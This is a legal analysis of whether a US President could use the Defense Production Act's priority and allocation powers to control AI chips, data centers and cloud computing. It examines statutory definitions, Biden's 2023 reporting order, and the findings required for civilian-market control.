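# Presidential Power over AI Computing under the Defense Production Act

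## What the Defense Production Act is and why AI computing raises a new question

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a US federal law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. The government can use it to put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, make a company accept a contract, spend money to build up an industry, and decide who gets scarce goods. AI has renewed debate about the law because training and running AI models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and a few companies own most of them. No President has publicly tried to use the DPA to decide who gets that computing power, and it remains unsettled whether one could do so without a vote of Congress or a court's permission.

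Harry Truman signed the act in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, when the government feared running short of supplies. Later presidents also used it outside wartime. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2022 baby formula shortage, a California energy crisis and the aftermath of a hurricane. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University who studies industrial policy, told AP that the act is one of the government's most powerful and adaptable industrial policy tools. Critics worry about that adaptability. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law made for war mobilization has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. He points to the subsidies that administrations of both parties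 have given to favored industries as their idea of national defense broadened.

Titles I, III and VII of the act remain in force; the others have lapsed. Title I, on priorities and allocations, gives the president the powers to command, and almost every question about applying the act to AI computing depends on it.

Title III lets the President use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to help companies expand the supply of critical goods. Lawmakers have appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an overview by the Congressional Research Service. In April 2026 President Trump used Title III for a series of energy projects, including natural gas transmission and storage.

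Title VII contains the definitions and some smaller powers. The government can use it to arrange voluntary agreements among companies, keep a pool of executives ready for government service, and demand information. The power to demand information is the only part of the DPA that a President has so far applied to AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to require developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump rescinded the order at the start of his second term.

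### The three powers in section 101(a)

The act's powers to command are in section 101(a), codified at 50 U.S.C. 4511(a) under the title *Priority in contracts and orders*. This provision is a single long sentence that grants three powers in two numbered clauses.

The priority power lets the President require a company to perform contracts that the President deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any of its other contracts, except employment contracts. An order with this priority is called a rated order. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the government used this power to obtain food, bottled water, manufactured housing and repairs to the electrical system. A bottler that had promised its next thousand pallets to a supermarket chain would ship to the relief agency first, and the supermarkets would get their water later.

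The same clause authorizes compelled acceptance, which means the President may require any person "he finds to be capable" of performing a defense order to accept it and carry it out, even if that person does not want the contract. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations did something close to this during California's energy crisis. They used the DPA to keep gas and electricity suppliers selling to California utilities when suppliers had good reason to doubt that the utilities could pay.

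The allocation power, in the second clause, is the broadest of the three. It lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in any manner, on any conditions and to any extent the President thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. The clause does not mention contracts, so the government can tell the owners of a good who should receive it without buying anything itself. In March 2020, for example, Trump authorized the Secretary of Health and Human Services to decide the nationwide allocation of all health and medical resources needed against COVID-19, including their distribution in the civilian market. Under an order of that kind, a mask maker that had planned to supply hardware stores could have to supply hospitals instead.

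The main restraint in section 101 is that the President must make a "civilian-market finding" of scarcity and hardship before the government uses these powers to control the general distribution of a material among civilians. Trump made that finding for protective equipment and ventilators in the mask order.

Lawyers divide these powers in different ways. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) separates priority from compelled acceptance and allocation. This is a sensible way to describe how intrusive each power is. Defense orders, including those for software and IT services, routinely go ahead of other orders, but the government rarely forces a company to take on new work or redistributes its output, and those uses are largely untested.

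The Act instead ties compelled acceptance to priority, as a means of "assuring such priority", and treats allocation separately. This matters for AI because a President who relies on compelled acceptance needs a contract, something to buy and a supplier able to provide it, while one who relies on allocation needs none of these and can also attach conditions.

### What AI compute is, and who holds it

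AI compute, as this report uses the term, has three layers. The first is accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations that AI models need. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. The second is data centers, which house the accelerators and supply the electricity, cooling and networking that let many thousands of chips work on one job. The third is rented computing time. A cloud company keeps the chips and the building and sells the use of them by the hour or under contracts that run for years.

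A chip is an object and a data center is a plant, but rented computing time is closer to a service. The Act's allocation clause covered only "materials and facilities" until Congress added "services" in 1991.

Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same combined peak speed. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and the chips drew over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The total has certainly grown since.

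Ownership of AI compute is increasingly concentrated. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of that share to Google's own TPU chips.

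The companies best known for AI often rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. The estimates below, for five leading developers at the end of 2025, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover research, training and running finished models for customers.

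| Developer | Estimated use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

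The ranges are wide, for Google and Meta because outsiders cannot see how a parent company divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, compared with a world total of more than 15 million, which suggests that others held most AI compute. Epoch AI also judges that much of it lies outside the leading laboratories.

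The industry these figures describe is also changing quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and its data center capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. SpaceX has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the same company can develop AI and rent computing power to its competitors.

Under the DPA, a President could in principle reach most of the world's AI compute, or at least its owners, through orders to five American companies. Korean War officials allocating metals had to deal with far more firms. However, the ownership shares include chips anywhere in the world, and a data center abroad raises problems that one in Virginia does not. The company that receives an order also may not be the one that bears the loss. If the government directed a cloud company to give a tenth of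 its accelerators to a defense project, the company would have to obey, and some of the lost capacity might be OpenAI's or Anthropic's under a long-term contract.

### Why the question is new

Rozenshtein observes that Congress designed the DPA's powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories, and that they are an awkward fit for a dispute over AI. The dispute arose in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. It concerned what a model may do. The DPA is in some respects better suited to the separate question of who gets computing hardware, since chips are physical, scarce and countable, as copper was.

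Even so, computing time, unlike copper, cannot be stored. When a government redirects copper, the original buyer may get its metal a month later, but an hour of accelerator time that goes unused or to somebody else is lost. A developer that loses its cluster halfway through a training run may also lose much of the work's value. Accelerators are also unusually versatile. The same machines can run a chatbot, search for new drugs, plan military logistics or train the next frontier model, so whoever allocates them decides, to some extent, which AI systems are built and who builds them. Section 101 does not forbid this on its face, but Congress did not have it in mind in 1950 or 1991.

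There is little past practice to go by so far. News coverage up to December 5, 2026 contains no report of this or any earlier administration issuing an allocation order for AI compute. One may still exist, because an order to a single company need not become public, but a general reallocation of chips or cloud capacity would be hard to hide.

The government is, however, preparing to use the allocation power for energy. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on December 4, sets out how the department will place rated orders and issue allocation orders. It copies procedures that the Department of Energy has long had, and follows an executive order that gave Interior a share of the DPA's energy powers. The rule does not cover chips or cloud services, but it could affect data centers indirectly, because electricity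 supply limits how many accelerators a site can run.

### Four meanings of "without approval"

People who ask whether a President could take control of AI compute "without approval" may mean any of four questions, which may have different answers.

Section 101 gives the allocation authority directly to the President and does not mention a congressional vote on individual orders. Under Title III, by contrast, the Congressional Research Service notes that section 303 purchases and subsidies exceeding $50 million need an act of Congress. The lawmakers who wrote the DPA could have required a vote on allocation too, but did not. Congress has kept a time limit on most DPA powers, which end on December 11, 2026 unless it acts again, under an extension printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

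Section 101 does not require a court to approve an order before it is issued, whereas police generally need a judge's warrant to search a house. The President, or an official to whom the President has delegated the power, decides what national defense requires, and the order itself creates the company's duty to comply.

Congress could later amend the DPA to stop the order, but a President who has just issued an order is unlikely to sign a bill that cancels it. Congress's practical options are therefore those that don't need the President's signature. Because the DPA has an expiry date, Congress has more leverage than it would over a permanent law.

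Lawyers disagree most about whether a court could later stop an order, because judges have had few chances to rule on how far the allocation power goes. The DPA carries criminal penalties for disobedience, so Rozenshtein expects a company that objected to an order to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

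## Whether chips, data centers and cloud computing are "materials, services, and facilities"

The government can use a rated order to buy almost anything that national defense requires, but the allocation power covers only materials, services and facilities. A President who wanted to decide who gets AI compute would have to classify each part of it as at least one of these.

Section 702 of the Act defines "materials," "services," and "facilities." The table gives the operative words from the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, along with two other terms that the definition of services relies on.

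| Term | Operative words |
|---|---|
| Materials | Raw materials, "commodities, articles, components (including critical components), products, and items of supply", and "any technical information or services ancillary to the use of" these things |
| Facilities | "All types of buildings, structures, or other improvements to real property", and "services relating to the use of" them, but not farms, places of worship or private homes |
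| Services | "Any effort that is needed for or incidental to" producing, delivering or using an industrial resource or critical technology item, building facilities, civil transportation, or "other national defense programs and activities" |
| Industrial resources | "Materials, services, processes, or manufacturing equipment" needed for "an efficient and modern national defense industrial base" |
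| Critical technology item | Materials "directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology", a term that includes any technology the President designates as essential to national defense |

The definitions of materials, services and facilities begin with "includes". Lawyers usually take that word to introduce examples, so something can qualify without being listed. The definitions of industrial resources and critical technology items begin with "means", which makes those lists complete.

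When Congress added services to the allocation clause in 1991, the Act did not define the word. Congress added a definition in 1992 in a general revision of section 702, and in 2009 it expanded the definition to include civil transportation and the catch-all for other defense programs. Under the catch-all, nearly any effort that a genuine defense program needs is a service, so a dispute about whether something is a service is likely to become a dispute about what "national defense" means.

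A graphics processor is an industrial resource if an efficient and modern defense industry needs it, which is a question of fact. Whether it is a critical technology item depends largely on the President, who can designate the technology behind it. The definition of critical technology also referred to technologies named in certain government plans until 2009, when Congress removed that reference but kept the President's power to designate.

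Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, concludes that GPUs likely meet one definition or the other. The paper argues for a government-owned cloud, and much of it is about buying chips under Title III, but the definitions apply throughout the Act. As evidence, Dodge cites $4.6 billion of federal spending on AI in 2023, nearly all of it initiated by the Department of Defense. He also notes that the government treats information technology, including cloud computing, as one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The Reagan administration set some precedent in the 1980s by using the DPA to support research into machine intelligence and microelectronics.

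### Chips in storage and chips in use

An accelerator in a warehouse is a material because it is an article and a product, and it becomes a component when a manufacturer builds it into a server. An owner challenging an order under the Act would have a stronger argument that the order did not serve national defense, or that the Act did not apply to chips stored abroad.

A company has a slightly stronger argument against an order for a chip already running in its data center. "Commodities" and "items of supply" suggest goods on their way to a buyer, and the company could argue that an installed accelerator is now part of its plant. An order to hand over the chip would then amount to requisition. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* dealt with requisition in a separate title. That title lapsed in 1953, and Congress formally repealed it in 2009.

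The government has the better argument on the definition. A graphics processor is still a product after it is installed, and if it did become part of the building, the President could allocate it as part of a facility. The Act's opening findings also mention diverting materials and facilities "from ordinary use to national defense purposes" when the government cannot meet defense needs in time any other way. Findings do not grant powers, but these make it hard to argue that Congress meant to exempt equipment already in use.

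The requisition argument is more promising as a limit on what an order can require. An order requiring a cloud company to run defense work on its own chips looks like allocation, but requiring the company to send those chips to an Army warehouse permanently looks much more like taking property.

### The building and its electricity

A data center is a building, and the definition of facilities excludes only farms, places of worship and private homes, with no exemption for commercial or industrial property. The generators, substations and cooling plant on the site are improvements to the land or, if not, products. The case for covering data centers is about as strong as the case for covering warehoused chips.

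Electricity from the grid is harder to classify. Section 106 designates energy as a strategic and critical material, but the designation gives the President no new authority over the mandatory allocation or pricing of any form of energy, including electricity. A President therefore cannot rely on the designation to send power to a data center, though section 106 does not remove any authority that section 101(a) already gave. The government would argue that electricity is a commodity that utilities sell by the unit, and that delivering it is at least a service. A utility could respond that Congress was cautious about energy and gave it its own provision, section 101(c), with separate findings.

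Section 101(c) would not help a data center much. Its purpose is to maximize domestic energy supplies, so it suits an order that gets turbines to a power plant sooner. In discussing this provision, *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021) suggests that officials might one day use the Act to route energy to server farms. Baker is a law professor at Syracuse University and a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. But a data center consumes energy, and the government would have to explain how favoring one increased the supply. Section 101(a) is a better basis for such an order, though the outcome is uncertain even there.

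### Rented computing time

A President could leave the chips where they are and tell a cloud company whose work to run on them. Whether the Act allows this depends mainly on what "services" means.

The government's argument is that customers could not use the chips in a cloud without people who schedule jobs, replace failed parts and keep the network working. If the chips are industrial resources or critical technology items, that work is a service. If a defense program needs the computing, the catch-all also covers the work.

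The Act covers a cloud company whether it provides services or rents out machines. The company's best argument that it doesn't provide services is that "effort" ordinarily means exertion by people, and a customer who starts a thousand GPUs with a short script is using a machine, much like somebody who rents a car. But if the customer is renting machines, the contract is for those machines, which are materials.

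The argument that the Act covers rented computing is therefore strong, though less certain than the argument that it covers chips. Baker finds surprisingly little litigation under the Act outside foreign investment review, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s, decades before Congress added services to the allocation clause.

The government could also rely on the definition of facilities, which includes services relating to the use of a building. This plainly fits a colocation company, which rents out floor space, power, cooling and security to customers who bring their own servers. It fits cloud computing less well. The government could argue that a data center has no use except computing, so anyone who rents computing there is using the building. However, a cloud customer is paying for servers and may not know which building they are in. A reading that broad would also cover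 surgery in a hospital and legal advice in an office, and Congress would have had little need to list services separately. Government lawyers would probably keep this argument as a fallback.

A cloud company may gain more by arguing that cloud computing is a material rather than a service. The civilian-market finding in section 101(b) concerns the general distribution of "any material" and does not mention services or facilities, so the government would prefer to call cloud computing a service. The text gives the company some support, since materials include services ancillary to the use of products, and renting out GPUs is arguably such a service.

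US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese firms could still rent time on the same kinds of chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*, in Gulf News, describes controls introduced in November 2026 to close that gap. Data centers anywhere in the world now need a US license to provide large volumes of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. These controls would be weak evidence under the DPA if a cloud company cited them to show that officials treat rental as a separate activity needing separate rules, because Congress has already put services in the allocation clause.

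### Model weights and staff

Computing power is of limited use to a defense agency without a model to run on it. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and a President probably could not allocate them.

The argument against counting AI models as "materials" is stronger than the argument for it. The best argument for coverage is that a model is a product, since companies sell access to it, and that its weights are technical information. But the other words in the definition, from minerals to items of supply, describe goods, and courts often read a general word such as "products" in light of the words around it. Technical information qualifies only if it is ancillary to the use of such goods. A GPU's drivers and manuals meet that test, but a model is not an accessory to the chip it runs on. Weights are also an odd thing to allocate, because a company that gives the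 government a copy still has its own.

The government's rated orders for software do not settle the point, because they rest on the priority power.

Rozenshtein notes that the government could also describe retraining a model as developing a critical technology item, which counts as a service. But Congress defined a critical technology item as a kind of material, so this argument works only if the model is a material. The catch-all about other defense programs is a better basis for requiring work on a model, although the power to require that work would not automatically give the government the model's weights.

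The Act gives a President even less scope to allocate people. The textual argument for allocating them is that services include "any effort", "person" is defined to include individuals, and the priority clause makes an exception for employment contracts but the allocation clause does not. Yet it would be strange for Congress to protect employment contracts in one half of a sentence and let the President assign workers to new jobs in the other. A court would also have to consider the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude. The President could direct a company to provide a service that its engineers perform, but nothing in Title I stops those engineers from resigning.

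The Act addresses talent through hiring. Section 703 lets agencies recruit outside the normal civil service rules, but with a cap on pay. Baker put the cap at $207,000 at 2019 rates and compared it with the $600,000 that a new computer science PhD could earn at a leading technology company. Section 710 lets the President employ outstanding experts without pay.

The question of whether the DPA covers a company's staff arose in November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Tom's Hardware, in *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*, relays a Washington Post report that Defense Secretary Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, discussed using the Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. The Act has no provision for choosing a company's chief executive, but one person familiar with the talks described forcing Nvidia to shift more of its production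 to military projects, which could have reduced its profits. If the report is accurate, the officials considered using a power over goods to influence who ran Nvidia. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

### Biden's 2023 order

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, imposed two sets of reporting duties. Companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful general models had to report on their training runs, on who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. In January 2024, *AI companies to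 start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies were about to start submitting their safety tests.

The order set temporary thresholds until the Commerce Department could write its own. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any cluster of machines in one data center that had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a combined theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s provide that peak in standard 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a cluster would need about 12 days to carry out 10²⁶ operations, so the two main thresholds covered projects of broadly similar size.

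The order relied on section 705, in Title VII, which lets the President obtain information necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, and information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Baker had suggested in 2021 that the government use this power to follow AI research and anticipate breakthroughs, though he expected that doing so would be controversial. Collecting information about AI under the Act had some precedent in the Commerce Department's 1994 assessment of the American AI industry.

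The order is reasonable evidence that the Biden administration regarded advanced AI and the computing clusters behind it as part of the industrial base that the DPA protects. Rozenshtein thinks the order makes it harder for a company to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all. The second Trump administration has little sympathy for the order, but it took a similar view of the Act's scope when Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

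Biden's order is poor evidence about allocation, however. Section 705 applies to information and does not depend on the words "materials, services, and facilities", so Biden's lawyers never had to decide whether those words covered a cluster. The government can ask a company many questions about property that the government has no power to redirect. Reporting also burdens a company much less than allocation does, since a cluster owner who files a report still has the whole cluster. No court ruled on the order before Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

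### Whether the objections apply to computing power

Republicans attacked the reporting rules as overreach. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), published by the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, makes that objection on legal grounds. It argues that the DPA exists to secure the supply of things needed for national defense, but that Biden used it to regulate a technology.

Mehra argues that section 705 lets the President demand information only to enforce or administer the Act, so the information has to serve the Act's purposes. But the order gave reasons such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and the displacement of workers, which Mehra considers too far from national defense. Mehra concludes that the reports would mainly have helped officials design future regulation, and adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine because of the subject's economic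 and political importance.

The point about the order's reasons is persuasive, since the President cited algorithmic bias as a ground for using a defense law. Mehra's reading of section 705 is less convincing. It focuses on the words about enforcing and administering the Act, although the paper also quotes the separate authority to gather information for studies of the industrial base. A survey of who owns the country's largest computing clusters fits that authority quite well, though the demand for safety tests may not.

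Mehra also argues that presidents have mostly used the Act for tangible things in short supply, such as minerals, ventilators and vaccine ingredients. Mehra considers uses further from that pattern, including those for meat-packing and baby formula, to be mistakes. The paper's argument is that AI, by contrast, is not in short supply, since the market had produced more than $214 billion in revenue since the order. This may be a fair point about AI models, but accelerators have often been scarce.

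Mehra accepts that a President could use the DPA to protect the supply of AI hardware for defense. The paper sets three conditions for a lawful order on AI: a concrete connection to national defense, a specific threat, and measures tied to a tangible defense need. An order reserving 20,000 accelerators for a named military program could meet all three. An order spreading computing power more evenly among AI companies, or slowing AI development in general, would probably fail. Mehra's approach is less restrictive than it first appears, because it would also let a President require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which is a heavier demand than requiring a report.

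Baker is more confident about the Act's scope. In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he argues that AI development needs hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computing capacity, and that a law that can secure those inputs and direct them toward defense is an important national security tool. He notes that Congress has extended the Act since 1950 to critical infrastructure and critical technologies. He suggests that the government could use Title I, for example, to reserve general-purpose chip capacity as companies move to specialized chips, and to get priority access to cloud computing.

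Baker thought government allocation of computing power was better suited to an emergency, such as a war or another country's AI breakthrough that gave it a decisive advantage, and he was not recommending it in 2021. He was much less sure how far the power went than whether it covered AI. He wanted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to give an opinion and Congress to provide guidance before a crisis. He said he would worry about electricity, cloud storage and computational capacity, among other things.

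He also found smaller gaps. The Act's definition of a "person" is broad enough to include a university, but the Commerce Department's regulations mention academic institutions in one definition and omit them from another. A university with its own supercomputer might go to court over that inconsistency.

Baker and Mehra therefore disagree mostly about whether the government can use the DPA to monitor and regulate AI companies. Their views on physical computing hardware are fairly close. Both accept that a President can use the Act to secure it for defense, and expect trouble when the connection to defense is weak.

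Congress has not tried to settle the definitions. The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a House bill that the Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April, would leave the definitions of materials, services and facilities as they are, with no mention of chips, cloud computing or AI models. The bill would broaden the definition of national defense to include more public health work. It would also narrow section 705 by deleting the words "or appropriate, in his discretion", which would make a future order like Biden's harder to defend.

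## What the President must find before allocating computing power

Section 101(a) lets the President allocate chips or cloud computing to whatever extent "he shall deem necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". This test is easy to meet. The word "deem" leaves the judgment to the President. An order can be appropriate without being necessary, so the President need not rule out other solutions. Section 101(a) does not require a war, a declared emergency, a shortage or a written explanation. A pending House bill would delete "or appropriate".

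Two other provisions limit the President more: the Act's definition of national defense and the civilian-market finding in section 101(b). That finding concerns scarcity and hardship and applies only to some orders.

### How far national defense extends

The Act's original 1950 definition of national defense was fairly narrow. It covered military operations, the work of the Atomic Energy Commission, and what other agencies did if defense was a substantial part of their job. Congress has since expanded the definition substantially, according to a 2023 Congressional Research Service history of the Act. It added space in 1970, energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. In 2009 it added homeland security and help for other countries' critical infrastructure.

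The current definition of "national defense" covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law.

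The words "programs" and "directly related" are the main limits. A President has to connect an order to something identifiable, and a general aim of strengthening the country is too vague. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), which delegates most of the President's powers under the Act, sets a similar limit. Officials can usually use Title I only for programs that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has already determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate for national defense.

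Military AI fits the definition most easily. If the Defense Department is building a model to plan supply convoys, reserving accelerators to train it supports a military production program. A company could argue that running a finished model in combat falls outside the current definition because it is a military operation. The 1950 definition covered military operations, while the current one refers to military production and construction. The argument would probably fail, because using a military tool is directly related to producing it.

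The military share of a general-purpose model is harder to determine. Suppose a company trains one model and sells it to both the Pentagon and millions of office workers. The Act does not require defense to be the main use, and the government could argue that the Pentagon can't have the model without the whole training run. This argument is good only if the Pentagon has a definite plan for the model, rather than a hope of finding a use later. In a 2026 memo quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, Hegseth called for an "AI-first warfighting force". An aim that broad could connect almost any advanced model to defense, so a court would have reason to ask which program an allocation order served.

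Defense against AI-enabled cyberattacks also fits the Act's definition of national defense, which covers both protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. The Act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating impact on national security, including national economic security and public health and safety. The power grid and the main payment networks should qualify. Because protection is covered, the President would not have to wait for an attack. An order giving electric utilities enough accelerator time to search their control software for flaws would be well within the definition of national defense.

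The government could also justify this as emergency preparedness, but that basis is less certain. The Stafford Act covers preparation for hazards, including "man-caused" events, which Mehra reads as deliberate acts such as terrorism, sabotage and military attack. A cyberattack that shut down the grid would surely count. But the DPA covers only preparedness activities under Title VI of the Stafford Act, so the government would need a program under that title, which it would not need if it relied on protecting critical infrastructure instead.

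Mehra would also require the problem to have national repercussions, not just effects on one region, group or industry. An order to protect the grid would pass this test, but an order to help a single retailer recover from a hack would not. This is a sensible reading of "so vital to the United States" for infrastructure, though the definition of national defense has no separate rule about scale.

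Winning a commercial race with China is the hardest purpose to justify, because the Act's definition of national defense does not mention commercial technology. The definition includes energy production, so President Trump did not need a new theory of national defense when he determined in October 2026 that petroleum production and refining were essential to it.

The Act's references to competitiveness and economic security are not enough to justify allocating computing power just to help an American company compete. The government could cite the Act's opening findings, in which Congress said that the overall competitiveness of American industry deeply and directly influences the industrial capacity used for defense. But the findings explain why Congress passed the law, and they do not add to a definition that begins with "means". The definition of critical infrastructure mentions national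 economic security only as something that the loss of a vital system could damage, and an American company that loses customers to a Chinese competitor has not lost a vital system. Congress also asked for plans under the Act to give due consideration to "efficiency and competition", and a President would find that hard to reconcile with taking computing power from several American developers to help one of them.

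A President could avoid much of this difficulty by describing the race as military. If the Pentagon had a program to match a Chinese military capability and needed a better model for it, the President could base the order on that program, even if an American company also profited. The order's strength would then depend largely on what officials had written down before the President issued it.

An order's stated purpose can also conceal a different one. Pentagon officials reportedly considered using an order to get Huang reinstated at Nvidia, though its stated purpose would have been to promote military production.

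### What the civilian-market finding requires

Before using Title I to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the President must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense". The President must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without a "significant dislocation" of the material's normal civilian distribution, severe enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

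The Act does not define scarcity, appreciable hardship or critical material. Executive Order 13603 defines a related term, "strategic and critical materials", as materials that the country would need in a national emergency, does not produce in sufficient quantities and could lose access to. This definition does not control the meaning of section 101(b), but it describes accelerators well, since most advanced ones are made in Taiwan.

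Under the hardship requirement, the President has to consider what would happen to civilians if the government met its defense needs by other means, usually rated orders. A shortage of chips among civilians is not enough to meet the requirement.

If the Pentagon needed 500,000 accelerators from one manufacturer within three months and used rated orders, its orders would be filled first. Hospitals, universities and start-ups waiting for that manufacturer's chips might get none for months, while customers of other manufacturers would lose nothing. A general allocation could spread the loss more evenly. Section 101(b) therefore lets the President control civilian distribution when defense purchases would otherwise disrupt it badly.

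A small defense program is unlikely to meet this requirement, even if everyone else is very short of chips. An order for 20,000 H100s would be about 0.13% of the world's computing power in January 2026. The Pentagon could get that many with rated orders without most other customers noticing.

The Act does not require the President to publish evidence for the finding. Trump's 2020 finding about medical supplies was a single sentence. For chips, a Commerce Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market* (2014), has the Secretary make the finding in writing and the President approve it. In March 2026 Trump confirmed that agency heads can generally use powers already delegated to them without first making a recommendation to him, as the law firm Covington explains in *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026). But the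 civilian-market finding still needs the President's approval.

### Which orders need the finding

Lawyers could disagree about whether every Title I order needs this finding. The Congressional Research Service writes in its August 2026 overview that the President may not use Title I authorities without the finding. If that were correct, the Pentagon could not put a priority rating on an order for a single server unless the President had found that servers were scarce and that civilians would otherwise suffer.

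Section 101(b) of the Act requires the finding only when the President uses these powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." A rated order for one server does not control general distribution, and neither does an order requiring one cloud company to reserve part of a data center for the Navy.

Practice also supports the narrower reading. The Defense Department puts a priority rating in virtually all of its eligible contracts, and it could hardly do so if each material needed a presidential finding. In *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), the rule that sets out how the Commerce Department uses Title I, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security applied the finding to control of general civilian distribution and dealt separately with "a narrower use of allocations authority".

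Congress wrote the broader restriction explicitly in section 101(c), the provision on energy supplies. That section requires findings before the President can "require priority performance of contracts or orders" or control distribution in the marketplace, whereas section 101(b) does not mention priority performance. The Congressional Research Service's sentence is therefore best read as an overbroad summary. The difference would also matter under the pending House bill, which puts new emergency conditions in section 101(b), where they would not apply to every rated order.

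For AI compute, the harder question is when an order becomes general. An order telling Microsoft to reserve 30,000 accelerators for a military program would not be general, while one giving hospitals, universities, banks and AI developers each a fixed share of the country's accelerators clearly would be. An order telling Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to reserve 30% of their capacity for defense falls between these two cases.

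The government would say that such an order only sets aside capacity for defense and lets the companies sell the remaining 70% as they like. The companies would reply that they hold 71% of the world's AI compute, so the order would remove about a fifth of the total from ordinary use. An order to five companies would rarely control general distribution in an industry with thousands of suppliers, but here it could. The companies have the better argument if the order also dictates which civilian customers lose capacity. Otherwise, the outcome is uncertain.

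An order that avoids the civilian-market finding must still meet the Commerce Department's policy on allocation. Under the 2014 rule, the department will allocate only if rated orders cannot meet defense needs, or if using them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption of supplies for normal economic activity. The rule also bars the department from rationing at the retail level. These limits resemble the civilian-market finding, but the executive branch set them itself and could change them without Congress.

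### Whether the finding covers cloud computing

Section 101(b) mentions only materials, so a President who wanted to redistribute rented computing time could argue that it is a service and that redistributing it requires no finding.

The Act's history gives this argument some force. The 1991 law that added services to the allocation power also rewrote the restriction on the energy power in section 101(c). The old restriction, which Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces in its notes on the provision, covered control of "materials and equipment". The new one covers "materials, services, and facilities". Congress did not change the word "material" in section 101(b), and courts often assume that Congress intends such differences.

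Presidents have nevertheless read the finding more broadly, to include services. Under Executive Order 13603, once the President approves the finding, a department may control the general distribution of "any material (including applicable services)". President Clinton's 1994 order on the same subject used the same words in parentheses, three years after Congress added services to the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote "material [or service]" when it described the finding in 2014, but the rule it adopted refers only to a material.

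The parentheses could mean that the government needs a finding before it controls a service, or that a finding about a material lets the government control the services that go with it. The practical result for cloud computing is similar, because the government could use a finding about accelerators to direct their rental. Neither interpretation supports redistributing cloud computing across the whole market without a finding.

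But a company could not rely on the order alone. A President can amend or revoke an executive order, and by its own terms this one creates no rights enforceable against the government. In court it would be evidence of how the executive branch has understood the Act since at least 1994, which is useful but not decisive.

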